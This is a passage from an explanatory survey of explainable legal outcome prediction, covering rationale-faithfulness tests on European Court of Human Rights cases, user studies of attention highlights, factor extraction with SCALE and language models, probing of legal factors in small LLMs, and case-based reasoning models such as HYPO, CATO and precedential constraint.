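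The F-scores give a different ranking. The model scored 0.77 with the full text, 0.73 with only the passages chosen by attention, and 0.58 with only those chosen by MaRC. The F-score depends on whether the predicted outcome is right, while the other measures track the model's confidence, which can fall without changing the prediction.

Rationales of different lengths are also hard to compare, because removing more text usually hurts the predictions more. The researchers therefore ran another test, in which they removed the same share of words for every method and then retrained the model on what was left. If a method had found the important words, the retrained model should do much worse. Attention did best in this test, and ISR did better than MaRC. Retraining also helps because a model trained only on complete cases may behave oddly when given fragments, so a drop in its confidence does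 not prove that the missing words mattered.

A vendor could thus truthfully advertise either MaRC or attention as the most faithful method, depending on the test.

### A human rights lawyer reads the rationales

Namazov and colleagues also asked whether the rationales would convince a lawyer. They took ten cases in which the court had found a violation of Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) or Article 8 (respect for private and family life). One legal expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert, who did not know the cases, saw only these passages and the ones chosen by MaRC and ISR. For each set, this expert judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

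MaRC's rationales met neither condition in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Many were unreadable and included fragments such as "stated that, based" and "non-enforcement (section 74)". In *Malayevy v. Russia*, which concerned a flat in Moscow and an eviction, ISR selected 25 fragments. More than half of them contained a paragraph number, often with the beginning of a date. Other fragments broke off just before the words that gave a fact its legal meaning.

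The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which kept the events in order. Order matters particularly under Article 6, where the complaint is often about how the proceedings unfolded. The expert's selections for the ten cases totalled 3,959 wordpieces, compared with 5,183 for MaRC, so MaRC did not fail by selecting too little text.

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have relied on the facts that a lawyer would consider important, and the extraction methods may have failed to show this. Or the methods may be right and the model responds to scraps of text around paragraph numbers, in which case the fragments would be a useful warning not to trust the prediction. A lawyer who sees "sold the" in dark blue cannot tell which explanation is correct, and the faithfulness tests can't show her because their results conflict.

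The test was stricter than ordinary use, because a lawyer with a highlighted document can read the rest of the sentence and the second expert could not. It was also very small, with ten cases and one assessor, although the researchers report that expert time had already cost them thousands of euros. They tried to replace the second expert with three language models from 2024, but the best agreement with the expert was only 0.40 out of a possible 1. Newer models might do better, but someone would have to compare them with experts in the same way before relying on them.

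### Comparing highlights with the facts that courts cite

An easier way to test plausibility is to use the court's own reasons. When the ECtHR explains a decision, it often refers back to particular paragraphs of the facts. *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) used 2,770 cases in which software could find these references, and checked whether the paragraphs that most influenced a LEGAL-BERT predictor were the ones the judges had cited.

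Their predictor chose among three answers for each article of the Convention: the applicant did not invoke it, the applicant invoked it and the court found a violation, or the applicant invoked it and the court found none. The researchers scored the paragraphs with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation shows what led the model to one answer rather than a particular alternative, such as "no violation" rather than "violation", which is closer to how a lawyer would put the question.

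The correlations between these scores and the judges' citations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For random scores, the correlations reached 0.045. A few of the correlations were statistically significant, but they were far too weak to be of practical use.

In one case, a father complained about proceedings over contact with his young daughter. The court found a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 6, and the model correctly predicted no violation of Article 6. The paragraph that the contrastive method ranked highest is about a domestic court's refusal to change the contact arrangements because the father had not submitted the required documents. This supports the prediction, and the judgment also cites it. But according to the second-ranked paragraph, M.E., who was supposed to bring the girl to meetings, had refused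 to cooperate. Staliūnaitė and colleagues read this as favouring a violation. The paragraph that integrated gradients ranked highest is about an order that gave the father four hours a week with his daughter, partly because she had seemed pleased to see him. The researchers thought this also pointed towards a violation.

All three paragraphs are relevant to the dispute, but they don't explain why the model predicted that the trial was fair. A lawyer could easily take them as signs that the model had "understood" the case.

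The comparison with citations is imperfect, because a judge may mention a fact only to tell the story and may leave out one that influenced the decision. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues in which experts agreed little on which passages explained an outcome. Some mismatch between a model and one set of human reasons is therefore normal, but correlations this close to zero are harder to explain this way.

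Weak correlations could also result from poor highlighting methods, even if the model reasons well. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore tried concept erasure, a test that does not involve highlights. It trains a simple classifier to detect a legal concept from the numbers the network uses to represent a case, then alters those numbers until no classifier of that type can detect the concept. If the predictor had relied on the concept, its predictions should now get worse.

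The researchers erased 27 concepts one at a time. Seven were types of legal argument, and 20 were factors and similar concepts from a model of reasoning about Article 6. They report that no erasure had a statistically significant effect on the predictions. The largest drop in F-score was 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Erasing seven types of argument lowered the F-score for cases in which the court found no violation from 0.39 to 0.13. But on another set of cases, erasing the same types raised this score from 0.13 to at least 0.40. Swings in both directions suggest that the test was too noisy to detect a moderate effect.

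The simple classifier could hardly detect many of the concepts even before the alteration, so there was little to erase. The network may never have represented those concepts, or it may have stored them in a form that such a classifier misses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the predictor represented the concepts without using them. It is somewhat better evidence that training on outcomes had not produced recognisable legal concepts. The model's F-scores, 78% for violations and only 17% for complaints that failed, fit this interpretation. A model that mostly recognises which article a complaint is about would do badly at telling violations from failed complaints.

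### Highlights for people who decide cases

Highlights might still help a person make a decision, even if they give a poor account of the model. Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, tested this with disputes over internet domain names. In these disputes, a trademark owner asks a panel to transfer a domain name that someone else has registered. The owner must establish three things:

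- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
- The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The holder registered the name and is using it in bad faith.

Software highlighted the case texts using the attention weights of a neural network trained to predict case outcomes. In an evaluation with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make decisions faster or more accurate. Participants had difficulty seeing how the highlighted text related to the issue before them.

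Suppose the software highlights a sentence saying that the holder runs a shop under the disputed name. Under the rules, the shop could show a legitimate interest if the business is genuine and began before the dispute. It could also show bad faith if it profits from customers who mistake it for the trademark owner's. The blue shading does not show which issue the sentence concerns or which side it helps, so the participant still has to do the legal analysis.

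An experiment of this size can miss a small benefit, so the study did not prove that highlights are useless for such decisions. Branting was less cautious elsewhere, writing that the approach "proved ineffective for decision support".

### Why editors and law students worked faster

Attention highlights had much better results in two other experiments. In both, people worked with complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit in the United States.

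Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied legally trained editors at Thomson Reuters who check a neural network's short summaries of plaintiffs' allegations against the complaints and correct them. For each word of a summary, the network assigns an attention weight to each word of the complaint. The researchers averaged these weights and displayed them as shades of blue. With these highlights, the median time per case fell from 148 to 83 seconds. A simpler kind of highlight, which marked the sentences whose wording overlapped most with the summary, saved no time.

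Only two editors took part, with 22 cases in each condition. Practice or easier cases may account for some of the gain. One editor's median time without highlights fell from 132 seconds in the first round to 72 seconds in the second, three weeks later, which was about as fast as this editor had been with attention highlights (73 seconds). The researchers did not measure the quality of the edited summaries.

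In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned the students to receive highlights, a one-sentence summary, both or neither. Students with neither took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with only highlights took 941, about 30% less. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The summary alone saved no time, and students given both were slower than those given only highlights.

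It is not clear how the highlights helped. Students who had them were no better at the questions whose answers were highlighted. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, also recorded which part of the complaint was on the screen at every second, and found that students with highlights divided their time between the parts in the same proportions as students without them. (This analysis compared only students who also had the summary, so it left out the fastest group.)

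Nielsen and colleagues describe the early evidence on highlighting as inconsistent, with results differing between Norkute's editors and Branting's participants. Differences between the tasks can explain much of the inconsistency. A student looking for the state in which a company has its address for service can find the answer in the words of the complaint, and she knows when she has found it. If a highlight leads her to the wrong place, she loses a few seconds. But no sentence in a domain-name case settles whether the holder acted in bad faith. Someone has to weigh the facts against a legal standard, and highlights that help them find those facts sooner may save little of that work.

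The networks also had different tasks. To summarise allegations, a network has to use the passages that state them, so its attention is likely to fall on text that an editor also needs. A network that predicts outcomes can use anything that is correlated with winning, including the name of an advice centre.

Still, the experiments also differed in their participants, texts and software, and none of them gave the same people both tasks, so the explanation is likely but not proven. In the student experiment, the question closest to a legal judgment was whether the plaintiff should win. Highlights did not change the students' answers, but the question had no correct answer, so the researchers could not have measured an improvement.

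Neither experiment shows that highlights help people notice a wrong prediction. Nielsen and colleagues deliberately used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the machine's summary ready to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 summaries met. Norkute and colleagues did report one case in which the highlights helped an editor correct a summary that described an insurance dispute as a car accident. But in their interviews, one editor felt that the system had looked at the whole case, "so even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". Another comment was that an injury would have shown up in light blue if the complaint had mentioned one. The network actually read only about the first 4,800 words of a complaint and left the rest white, so an injury described near the end of a long complaint would not have been highlighted.

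Branting argues that a useful explanation has to consist of concepts that are legally meaningful or rooted in the facts of the case. The statement "the domain name contains the whole trademark" meets this condition, because a lawyer can check it against the text and knows that it bears on confusing similarity. After the disappointing test with highlights, Branting and colleagues turned to SCALE, a method that labels such facts in the text and bases the prediction on the labels.

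## How can legally meaningful facts be extracted from case texts?

Lawyers compare cases by their factors, but courts publish prose, so somebody has to find the factors in the prose first. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) illustrates this step with a US trade secret dispute. A company sues a former employee for stealing its secrets. The employee knew that the information was confidential, but the company had no security measures and had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. Three entries from a standard list of 26 trade secret factors describe the dispute:

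- *Knew-Info-Confidential* (F21) favours the company.
- *No-Security-Measures* (F19) favours the employee.
- *Waiver-of-Confidentiality* (F23) favours the employee.

The list of factors comes from CATO, a 1990s program that taught law students to argue from cases. An earlier dispute, which the plaintiff lost for lack of security measures, has only factor F19. Once both disputes are represented as factors, a program can find what they share and where they differ.

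Legally meaningful facts are hard to extract because the wording of an opinion does not always show which facts apply to the case. An opinion may never use the words "security measures" and report only that the plans were on a shared drive that every employee could open. Another may discuss security measures at length because a different company took them in a different case. Researchers long read opinions and marked the factors by hand. Software needs such marked examples to learn from, and this need is one of the main constraints on legal text analysis that Ashley (2019) describes in *Automatically Extracting Meaning from Legal Texts*. Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues (2025) still found that datasets for judgment prediction lacked the high-quality annotation that legal reasoning and explanation require.

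### How SCALE labels 16,000 decisions from a sample of 25

Branting and colleagues designed SCALE (semi-supervised case annotation for legal explanations) to keep this manual work to a minimum. They applied it to the same kind of domain-name disputes in which their highlights had not helped people decide. It works in four steps:

1. Two annotators label sentences in 25 of the roughly 16,000 published decisions. They work on the part in which the panel sets out its findings. A label records the role of the sentence (a factual finding, for example, or a party's contention), the issue it concerns, the factor, and whether the factor is present or absent.
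2. Software copies the labels to similar sentences in other decisions. In a version from 2019, it turned each of 2.6 million sentences into an embedding by averaging the embeddings of the words, and sorted the sentences into 512 clusters. For each label, it found the 10,000 sentences most similar to the labelled examples and gave the label to every cluster that contained one of them.
3. A model learns from the enlarged collection to predict which labels, or tags, apply to a case. It reads only the sections on the facts and the parties' contentions, because a new dispute has no findings yet.
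4. Another model learns to predict the outcome from the tags alone.

The two annotators had no legal training. On six decisions that both labelled, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for issues and 0.68 for factors, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The team wanted a method that a public agency could use without hiring people who know both law and software.

The copying step takes little effort but is imprecise. "The panel was properly constituted" and "the panel was not properly constituted" differ by one word, so their embeddings are close together. The team added the positive or negative value to each tag to reduce this problem, but two sentences with opposite meanings can still fall in the same cluster and receive the same tags.

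### From a sentence to a rule

In a 2012 dispute over the trademark TURBOFIRE, the domain holder had registered domain names that contained the mark with a hyphen in the middle. Several led to online shops selling products similar to the trademark owner's. The panel found that the domain holder was trying to draw the owner's customers by creating confusion about who ran the shops.

The annotators labelled this sentence as a factual finding on the issue of bad faith, with the factor *Confusion4CommGain* (confusion for commercial gain). The panel then wrote, "Such use constitutes bad faith under paragraph 4(b)(iv) of the Policy." The annotators gave this second sentence the same issue and factor, but labelled it as a legal finding. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* explains that the factor corresponds directly to that paragraph of the rules for domain-name disputes, which treats deliberately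 using such confusion for profit as evidence of bad faith.

If SCALE gives this tag to a passage in a new complaint, a lawyer can see which issue the passage concerns, which side it helps and which rule makes it relevant. She can also disagree with the tag, for example because the shop sells something so different that nobody would confuse the two businesses.

The model that predicts the outcome receives only the tags, so the rest of the text cannot affect its prediction directly. If the tenant's case from earlier went through such a system, the name of the Harbour Street advice centre could raise her predicted chances only indirectly, by making the tagging model more likely to tag her as having reported the leak promptly. The list of tags therefore shows exactly what went into the outcome model, but not why the tagging model assigned those tags.

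### Scores on domain-name disputes

Panels order a transfer of the domain name in about 91% of these disputes, so the hard part is recognising the cases that the trademark owner loses. In a preliminary 2019 test, the team predicted outcomes from tags that the software had copied to the published decisions. The model caught 73% of the owners' defeats, but only 30% of the defeats it predicted were real. Its overall accuracy works out at about 83%, which is lower than always predicting a transfer would score.

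The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a fairer measure for such lopsided data. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The tag-based model's figures give an MCC of about 0.4, while *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports 0.815 for an SVM that used the words of the findings instead of tags. Some of that difference arises because reducing a decision to a few dozen tags loses information. Both models worked from text in which the panel explains its decision, so neither score measures how well they could forecast a decision before it was made.

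Kevin Ashley later called SCALE a significant step and its results impressive for such a small sample, but he doubted that it would work as well elsewhere. Panels write their findings in a very consistent style, which makes it easy to copy labels from one decision to another, and the same few issues may recur in similar circumstances. Judges in ordinary courts vary much more in how they write and in the issues and circumstances they address.

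### Factors in ordinary court opinions

In *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors*, Gray, Savelka, Ashley and a colleague tested a classifier on more varied texts. In the United States, police who have stopped a car for a traffic offence may hold it until a drug-sniffing dog arrives only if they have reasonable suspicion, which courts judge from the officer's observations taken together. The team listed 19 factors that courts consider, such as nervousness, odd travel plans and strong air fresheners. Six law students and a recent graduate marked these factors in 211 opinions. Even after 10 to 15 hours of training, their agreement averaged a kappa of only 0.57.

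The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, to recognise the factors sentence by sentence. The table gives its F-scores for some of them.

| Factor | Examples in the test data | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's licence or identification | 11 | 0.95 |
| Physical appearance of nervousness | 62 | 0.90 |
| Earlier drug conviction or similar | 54 | 0.83 |
| Unusual travel plans | 14 | 0.72 |
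| Furtive movement | 19 | 0.67 |
| Licence plate or registration | 8 | 0.36 |
| Signs of hard travel | 6 | 0.00 |

The average over all test sentences was 0.98, but more than nine in ten of them contained no factor and were easy to label correctly. If every label counts equally, the average falls to 0.63. The lower number matters more to a lawyer whose case depends on an unusual fact, because the factors the classifier misses are the rare ones.

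Some errors came from sentences about the law. One opinion reported that a driver had appeared "excessively nervous", then explained that even law-abiding people get nervous around the police. Only the first statement describes a fact of the case, but the two use much the same words. In one run, the classifier failed to label the sentence about the driver.

In the annotated opinions, a driver's refusal to consent to a search appeared often where the court found reasonable suspicion and seldom where it did not. US law forbids courts to treat a refusal as a sign that drugs are present, but a model trained to predict outcomes from the tags would probably count it against the driver anyway. Its explanation would then be legally wrong even though it used only legal concepts, and better labelling would not fix this.

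### Leaving the legal reasoning to experts

Researchers at the University of Liverpool avoid this problem by letting a neural network find the factors but not weigh them. Legal experts help build a model of the law in which factors resolve issues and issues determine the outcome. If the law excludes a fact, the experts can leave it out. The team applied this approach to the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the Convention), using a hierarchical BERT to assign the factors.

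The network needs labelled examples. For *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon asked 27 final-year law students to read the court's legal reasoning and mark which of 23 elements of the model applied. The students gave the same answer about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Those who had studied the Convention agreed only slightly more than those who had not. Agreement does not guarantee that the labels are correct, and no legal expert produced a reference set to check them against.

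In a separate study, 41 students predicted from the facts whether the court would find a violation, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.25. People seem to agree more readily on whether a particular element is present than on who should win, which is a good reason to build explanations from such elements. However, the comparison is biased in favour of labelling elements, because the students who did so could read the court's reasoning.

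### Why does a factor apply?

An explanation that only lists factors may not satisfy the losing side. In *Explaining Factor Ascription*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss *Arco Industries v. Chemcast*, a dispute over the design of a grommet (a ring that lines a hole). Three factors favoured the defendant: outsiders had received the information, competitors knew it, and anyone could work it out by taking the product apart. Listing these factors would not answer Arco's main argument that a patent covered its design.

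If Arco had been right, its product would have been unique and the defendant's identical to it, so two factors in Arco's favour would have applied. The court rejected Arco's argument after comparing the patent with the defendant's grommet, which lacked a recess that the patent described. Arco needed an explanation of why those two factors did not apply.

*A. H. Emery v. Marcan Products* contained a factor that needed explaining. The defendants learned the plaintiff's secrets as its employees but never signed a nondisclosure agreement, so they denied any duty of confidence. The court held that they knew the information was confidential and owed their employer a duty of fidelity at the time.

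Mumford and colleagues suggest that users should be able to ask "why?" about any factor in an explanation and "why not?" about any factor missing from it. Precedents can answer some of these questions. If an earlier court treated an absence of 15 months as a long stay, an absence of 17 months is one too. The grommet's missing recess does not fit on such a scale. The researchers hope that attention weights will be more useful for factors than for whole outcomes, because "she did not sign an agreement" is much closer to the matching factor than that factor is to "the defendant wins". They present this as a question for experiments.

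### Language models as annotators

The students took two months to label the drug-stop opinions, and their work cost several thousand dollars. A language model can start from written instructions instead. In an early test that Mumford and colleagues cite, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) found evidence that GPT-4 might match competent human annotators on legal texts.

Results on the drug-stop opinions were less encouraging. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 almost the same guidelines as the human annotators received, along with 40 sentences at a time. GPT-4 chose the same label as a legal expert for 80% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.41. About 90% of the sentences in these opinions contain no factor, so labeling every sentence as having no factor would have matched the expert more often. At least half of GPT-4's disagreements with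 the expert must therefore have been over sentences in which the expert found no factor.

An argument from precedent depends more on the list of factors for the whole case than on any single sentence. To compare GPT-4's list with the expert's, the researchers divided the number of factors that both found in a case by the number that either found. The average score was 0.63. If the expert finds four factors and GPT-4 finds three of those plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.60, so a typical case had roughly this many mistakes.

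The researchers also had two law students correct GPT-4's labels. The students worked faster with the labels than without them, and their agreement with the expert stayed the same. Gray and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on the model too much. But the students agreed with GPT-4 on 86% of sentences and with the expert on only 80%, so the model's labels may have influenced them somewhat. *Empirical legal analysis simplified* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same type of case, reports that automatic labelling made the work less burdensome and improved predictions of the outcomes.

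### Can a language model propose the factors?

All of these methods need a list of factors to look for, which most areas of law lack. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) tried to produce such a list automatically. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 the courts' analysis from 50 drug-stop opinions, ten at a time, and asked for recurring facts that supported the conclusion. The only example of a factor in the prompt came from trade secret law. A person who did not know the area of law then merged duplicates and clarified the definitions. In a fully automatic version, a language model did this step instead.

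To compare the lists, the researchers used language models to label opinions according to each list, then trained two simple predictors on the labels. The predictors reached MCCs of 0.56 and 0.66 with the experts' own list and an expert's labels. The list a person had refined also reached 0.56 at best, while the fully automatic lists reached at most 0.36. The test set had only about 35 cases, so small differences mean little.

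The proposed factors show more clearly that frequency in the texts was used rather than legal relevance. Every list, including the one refined by a person, contained the officer's training and experience. Opinions mention this constantly, but it bears on whether to believe the officer and is not a fact about the driver. The lists also contained the dog's reaction to the car, although the officer must have grounds for suspicion before the dog sniffs it.

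Llama generated one better proposal, "use of disguise or deception", with the example of packages wrapped in Christmas paper. Gray and colleagues traced the example to a Pennsylvania case in which an officer testified that smugglers wrap drugs this way around the holidays. None of the researchers had noticed the passage. They think disguise could be a new factor or a variant of "suspicious luggage", if other judges have relied on similar facts. Courts occasionally recognise new factors, which a fixed list would miss.

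### Factors inside language models

A model may label a passage correctly by detecting the legally relevant fact or by matching familiar wording. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 CATO factors in the internal representations of three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B).

Zhang and Ashley had another language model write almost 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor, and about 900 that expressed none. Other models checked the labels, and a human reviewer of 220 passages agreed with the labels on 217. Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through the three models and recorded the numbers that each network computed at three depths. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate passages with the factor from passages without it, using a weighted sum of these numbers. They did not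 change the language models.

The study reports its results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen passage containing the factor a higher score than a randomly chosen passage without it. If three passages contain the factor and four do not, there are twelve such pairs, and a classifier that ranks eleven correctly has an AUC of 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

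For every factor in every model, the best probe had an AUC of at least 0.998 on new passages. Zhang and Ashley then tested whether a smaller part of the network was enough. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's numbers as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best single feature for each factor had an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00, whereas five features picked at random averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

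These scores are high, but a classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words was also almost perfect. The passages with a given factor evidently shared enough vocabulary to identify it. Any network that retains information about the words in its input will therefore contain what a probe needs, whether or not it has anything like a concept of reverse engineering.

The probes also don't show whether the models use this information. The researchers trained the probes to find a factor, but the numbers the probes use may not affect the outcome a language model predicts or the argument it writes. Testing this would require suppressing or amplifying a feature and checking whether the model's answer changes, which Zhang and Ashley leave to future work.

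Some features also fail to distinguish between facts that differ in law. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best for both "the information could be learned by reverse engineering" and "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". These are separate factors, because a defendant may have stolen a design that it could have reverse-engineered.

The result still contrasts usefully with the experiment by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, in which simple classifiers could hardly detect many legal concepts in a network trained on ECtHR outcomes. But Zhang and Ashley's passages were two to four sentences long and each centred on one factor, whereas a real opinion mixes several factors with disputed facts and procedural history. A high AUC can also make a tool seem more useful than it would be in practice. A classifier with an AUC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of the passages with a factor and wrongly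 flag 10% of the others. If 20 passages in 1,000 contain the factor, it finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 others.

### How extraction errors spread

An argument from precedent usually needs several factors at once, so a small error rate on each factor can produce a large error rate overall. Suppose four factors matter in a case and the software gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With ten factors, it is about 35%. To get all four right in 90% of cases, the software would need an accuracy of about 97% on each.

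Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing text can cause several at once. The share of cases with all four factors right could be as high as 90%, if the errors always occur together, or as low as 60%, if they never do. Some errors also don't change the result. A tenant with strong evidence may win even if the software overlooks her prompt report of the leak.

In an early system for trade secret cases, Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus combined a logical model of the law with classifiers that found the factors in the text. According to Mumford and colleagues, the logical model was right in over 90% of cases when people had assigned the factors, but in fewer than 70% when the classifiers did. The legal reasoning was the same in both tests, so the whole loss of accuracy came from errors in identifying the factors. That work dates from 2009, and language technology has improved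 greatly since then.

A lawyer can catch some of these errors. If the software wrongly tags a passage as a waiver of confidentiality, she can read the passage and reject the tag. An overlooked factor is harder to notice because no passage is marked, and she may have to read the entire text to find it. If the display also listed the factors the software did not find, she would at least know what to look for.

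## How does case-based reasoning reach a prediction with arguments for both sides?

Most disputes have factors on both sides, so a list of factors is not enough to decide who should win. Suppose a company sues a competitor for copying the secret design of a valve. The competitor had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the company had taken security measures. But the company had shown the design to the competitor in negotiations, and anyone could work it out by taking a valve apart. The table compares this invented case with two invented precedents, using the factor numbers from CATO.

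| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve case | Nondisclosure agreement (F4), security measures (F6) | Disclosure in negotiations (F1), reverse-engineerable information (F16) | ? |
| Precedent A | Nondisclosure agreement (F4) | Disclosure in negotiations (F1), reverse-engineerable information (F16) | Plaintiff |
| Precedent B | Security measures (F6) | Disclosure in negotiations (F1), disclosure to outsiders (F10) | Defendant |

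A lawyer would ask which precedent is closer to the valve case and whether the differences matter. Since the 1980s, researchers have written programs that work in a similar way.

### Citing, distinguishing and rebutting

*Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes HYPO as the first legal program to reason with actual precedents. Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley developed it for US trade secret law and gave it 33 cases. HYPO compares cases on 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a dispute that can favour a side more or less strongly. One dimension is the number of people to whom the plaintiff disclosed its secret, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's claim.

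HYPO finds the best precedents by comparing which dimensions each one shares with the new case. It ranks one precedent above another only if the first shares every dimension that the second shares and at least one more. The number of shared dimensions doesn't matter by itself. If we apply this test to the factors in the valve case, precedent A shares F4, F1 and F16, while precedent B shares F6 and F1. Neither set contains the other, so HYPO would not rank either precedent above the other, and each side has one to cite.

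HYPO then produces an argument in three steps, which resemble an exchange between lawyers in court:

1. One side cites a precedent that its side won.
2. The other side distinguishes the precedent and cites counterexamples.
3. The first side rebuts, for instance by distinguishing the counterexamples.

Suppose the competitor's lawyer starts with precedent B, in which the plaintiff had security measures but disclosed its secret in negotiations, and lost. The company's lawyer distinguishes B because the plaintiff there had also told outsiders and the defendant had not signed a nondisclosure agreement. She then cites A as a counterexample. The competitor's lawyer needs to distinguish A, but the only difference is that the company also took security measures, which makes the company's case stronger.

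A rebuttal can also show that a party can win despite a weakness. In *USM v. Marson*, one of the disputes in HYPO's collection, the plaintiff could cite *Space Aero v. Darling*, which another plaintiff had won. The defendant could reply that USM, unlike Space Aero, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders. The plaintiff would then look for a precedent in which a company had made at least as many disclosures and still won.

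### Why a difference matters

Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO, the teaching program with the 26 trade secret factors. HYPO's dimensions can vary by degree, but CATO's factors are either present or absent. A hierarchy links the factors to the more general legal reasons they support. For example, security measures and confidentiality restrictions on outsiders who received the information both count in the plaintiff's favour because they show that the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret.

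Suppose a plaintiff cites a precedent in which the winning plaintiff had taken security measures, and the defendant objects that this plaintiff took no significant ones. If this plaintiff had bound all outsiders to confidentiality, CATO can play down the difference, because confidentiality and security measures support the same conclusion. If the new case contains nothing comparable, CATO can argue for the defendant that the difference is serious. The hierarchy also records conflicts between factors, such as when a waiver of confidentiality can cancel the effect of a nondisclosure agreement.

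Rissland and colleagues report a controlled experiment in which students learned the basic skills of arguing from cases as well with CATO as with an accomplished human instructor. This suggests that people with some legal training can follow arguments built from factors. The experiment did not test whether such arguments help anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

### When a precedent forces the result

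HYPO and CATO provided arguments and left the decision to the user. The philosopher John Horty wanted to know when earlier decisions leave a court only one consistent choice, which is called precedential constraint. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) starts from the idea that a decision must be consistent with how earlier courts weighed the reasons.

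The strictest version is the result model, which Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, expresses as a comparison of sets. A precedent won by one side forces the same result in a new case if the new case meets two conditions:

- It has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
- It has no factor for the other side that the precedent lacked.

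Let *W* be the factors that favoured the winner in the precedent, and *L* those that favoured the loser. Let *W*′ and *L*′ be the factors that favour the same two sides in the new case. The precedent forces the same result if *W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*, where ⊆ means "is contained in", because the new case is then at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was.

| | Precedent A (plaintiff won) | Precedent B (defendant won) |
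|---|---|---|
| Winner's factors in the precedent, *W* | F4 | F1, F10 |
| Same side's factors in the valve case, *W*′ | F4, F6 | F1, F16 |
| Is *W* contained in *W*′? | Yes | No, F10 is missing |
| Loser's factors in the precedent, *L* | F1, F16 | F6 |
| Same side's factors in the valve case, *L*′ | F1, F16 | F4, F6 |
| Is *L*′ contained in *L*? | Yes | No, F4 is new |
| Result | Plaintiff must win | Nothing forced |

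Precedent A therefore requires a decision for the company. If a nondisclosure agreement alone outweighed F1 and F16, an agreement together with security measures must outweigh them too. Precedent B meets neither condition, and it would have to meet both to decide the case. The competitor could argue that the ease of reverse engineering (F16) makes up for the missing disclosure to outsiders (F10), but no court has yet made that comparison, so B does not settle the question.

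An outcome is "forced" when consistency with precedent requires it, but this doesn't make it certain that a judge will decide that way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) acknowledge in *Precedential Constraint* that courts may not respect the constraint in practice, and point out that the result model seldom applies. CATO has 13 factors for each side, so there are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible comparisons between a set of plaintiff factors and a set of defendant factors. One precedent can settle many of these, but no realistic collection of precedents settles most of them.

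Horty's reason model lets a precedent settle more cases than the result model does, because it uses only the winner's factors that the court treated as sufficient. In an example from Prakken, a plaintiff who had taken security measures wins because the defendant obtained the secret by deception. Under the result model, the precedent applies only to later plaintiffs who have both factors. If the court considered the deception sufficient, the reason model also applies the precedent to plaintiffs who took no security measures. But someone has to identify the court's reason, and lawyers may read the same opinion differently.

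Even the reason model can miss cases that seem clear. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the product was unique but easy to reverse-engineer. The plaintiff had disclosed the information in negotiations, but the defendant knew that it was confidential. Bench-Capon and Atkinson compare *Mason* with two other disputes that plaintiffs won:

- In *K & G Oil Tool*, the uniqueness of the product outweighed the possibility of reverse engineering.
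- In *National Instrument Labs*, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed the disclosure in negotiations.

Neither precedent forces a result in *Mason* as a whole, because each lacks one of the defendant's factors. But together they settle both contested issues for the plaintiff, *K & G* on whether the information was valuable and *National Instrument Labs* on whether there was a confidential relationship. Courts also combine precedents this way. The judges in *Mason* cited three earlier decisions on whether the information was a trade secret, without comparing the rest of those disputes.

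### Predicting one issue at a time

The logical model that Ashley and Brüninghaus combined with text classifiers in 2009 was issue-based prediction (IBP). They had introduced it in 2003, using this division into issues to turn CATO's arguments into predictions. Its model of trade secret law comes mainly from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law. The plaintiff must establish both of the following:

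- The information was a trade secret, which means that it was valuable and the plaintiff made efforts to keep it secret.
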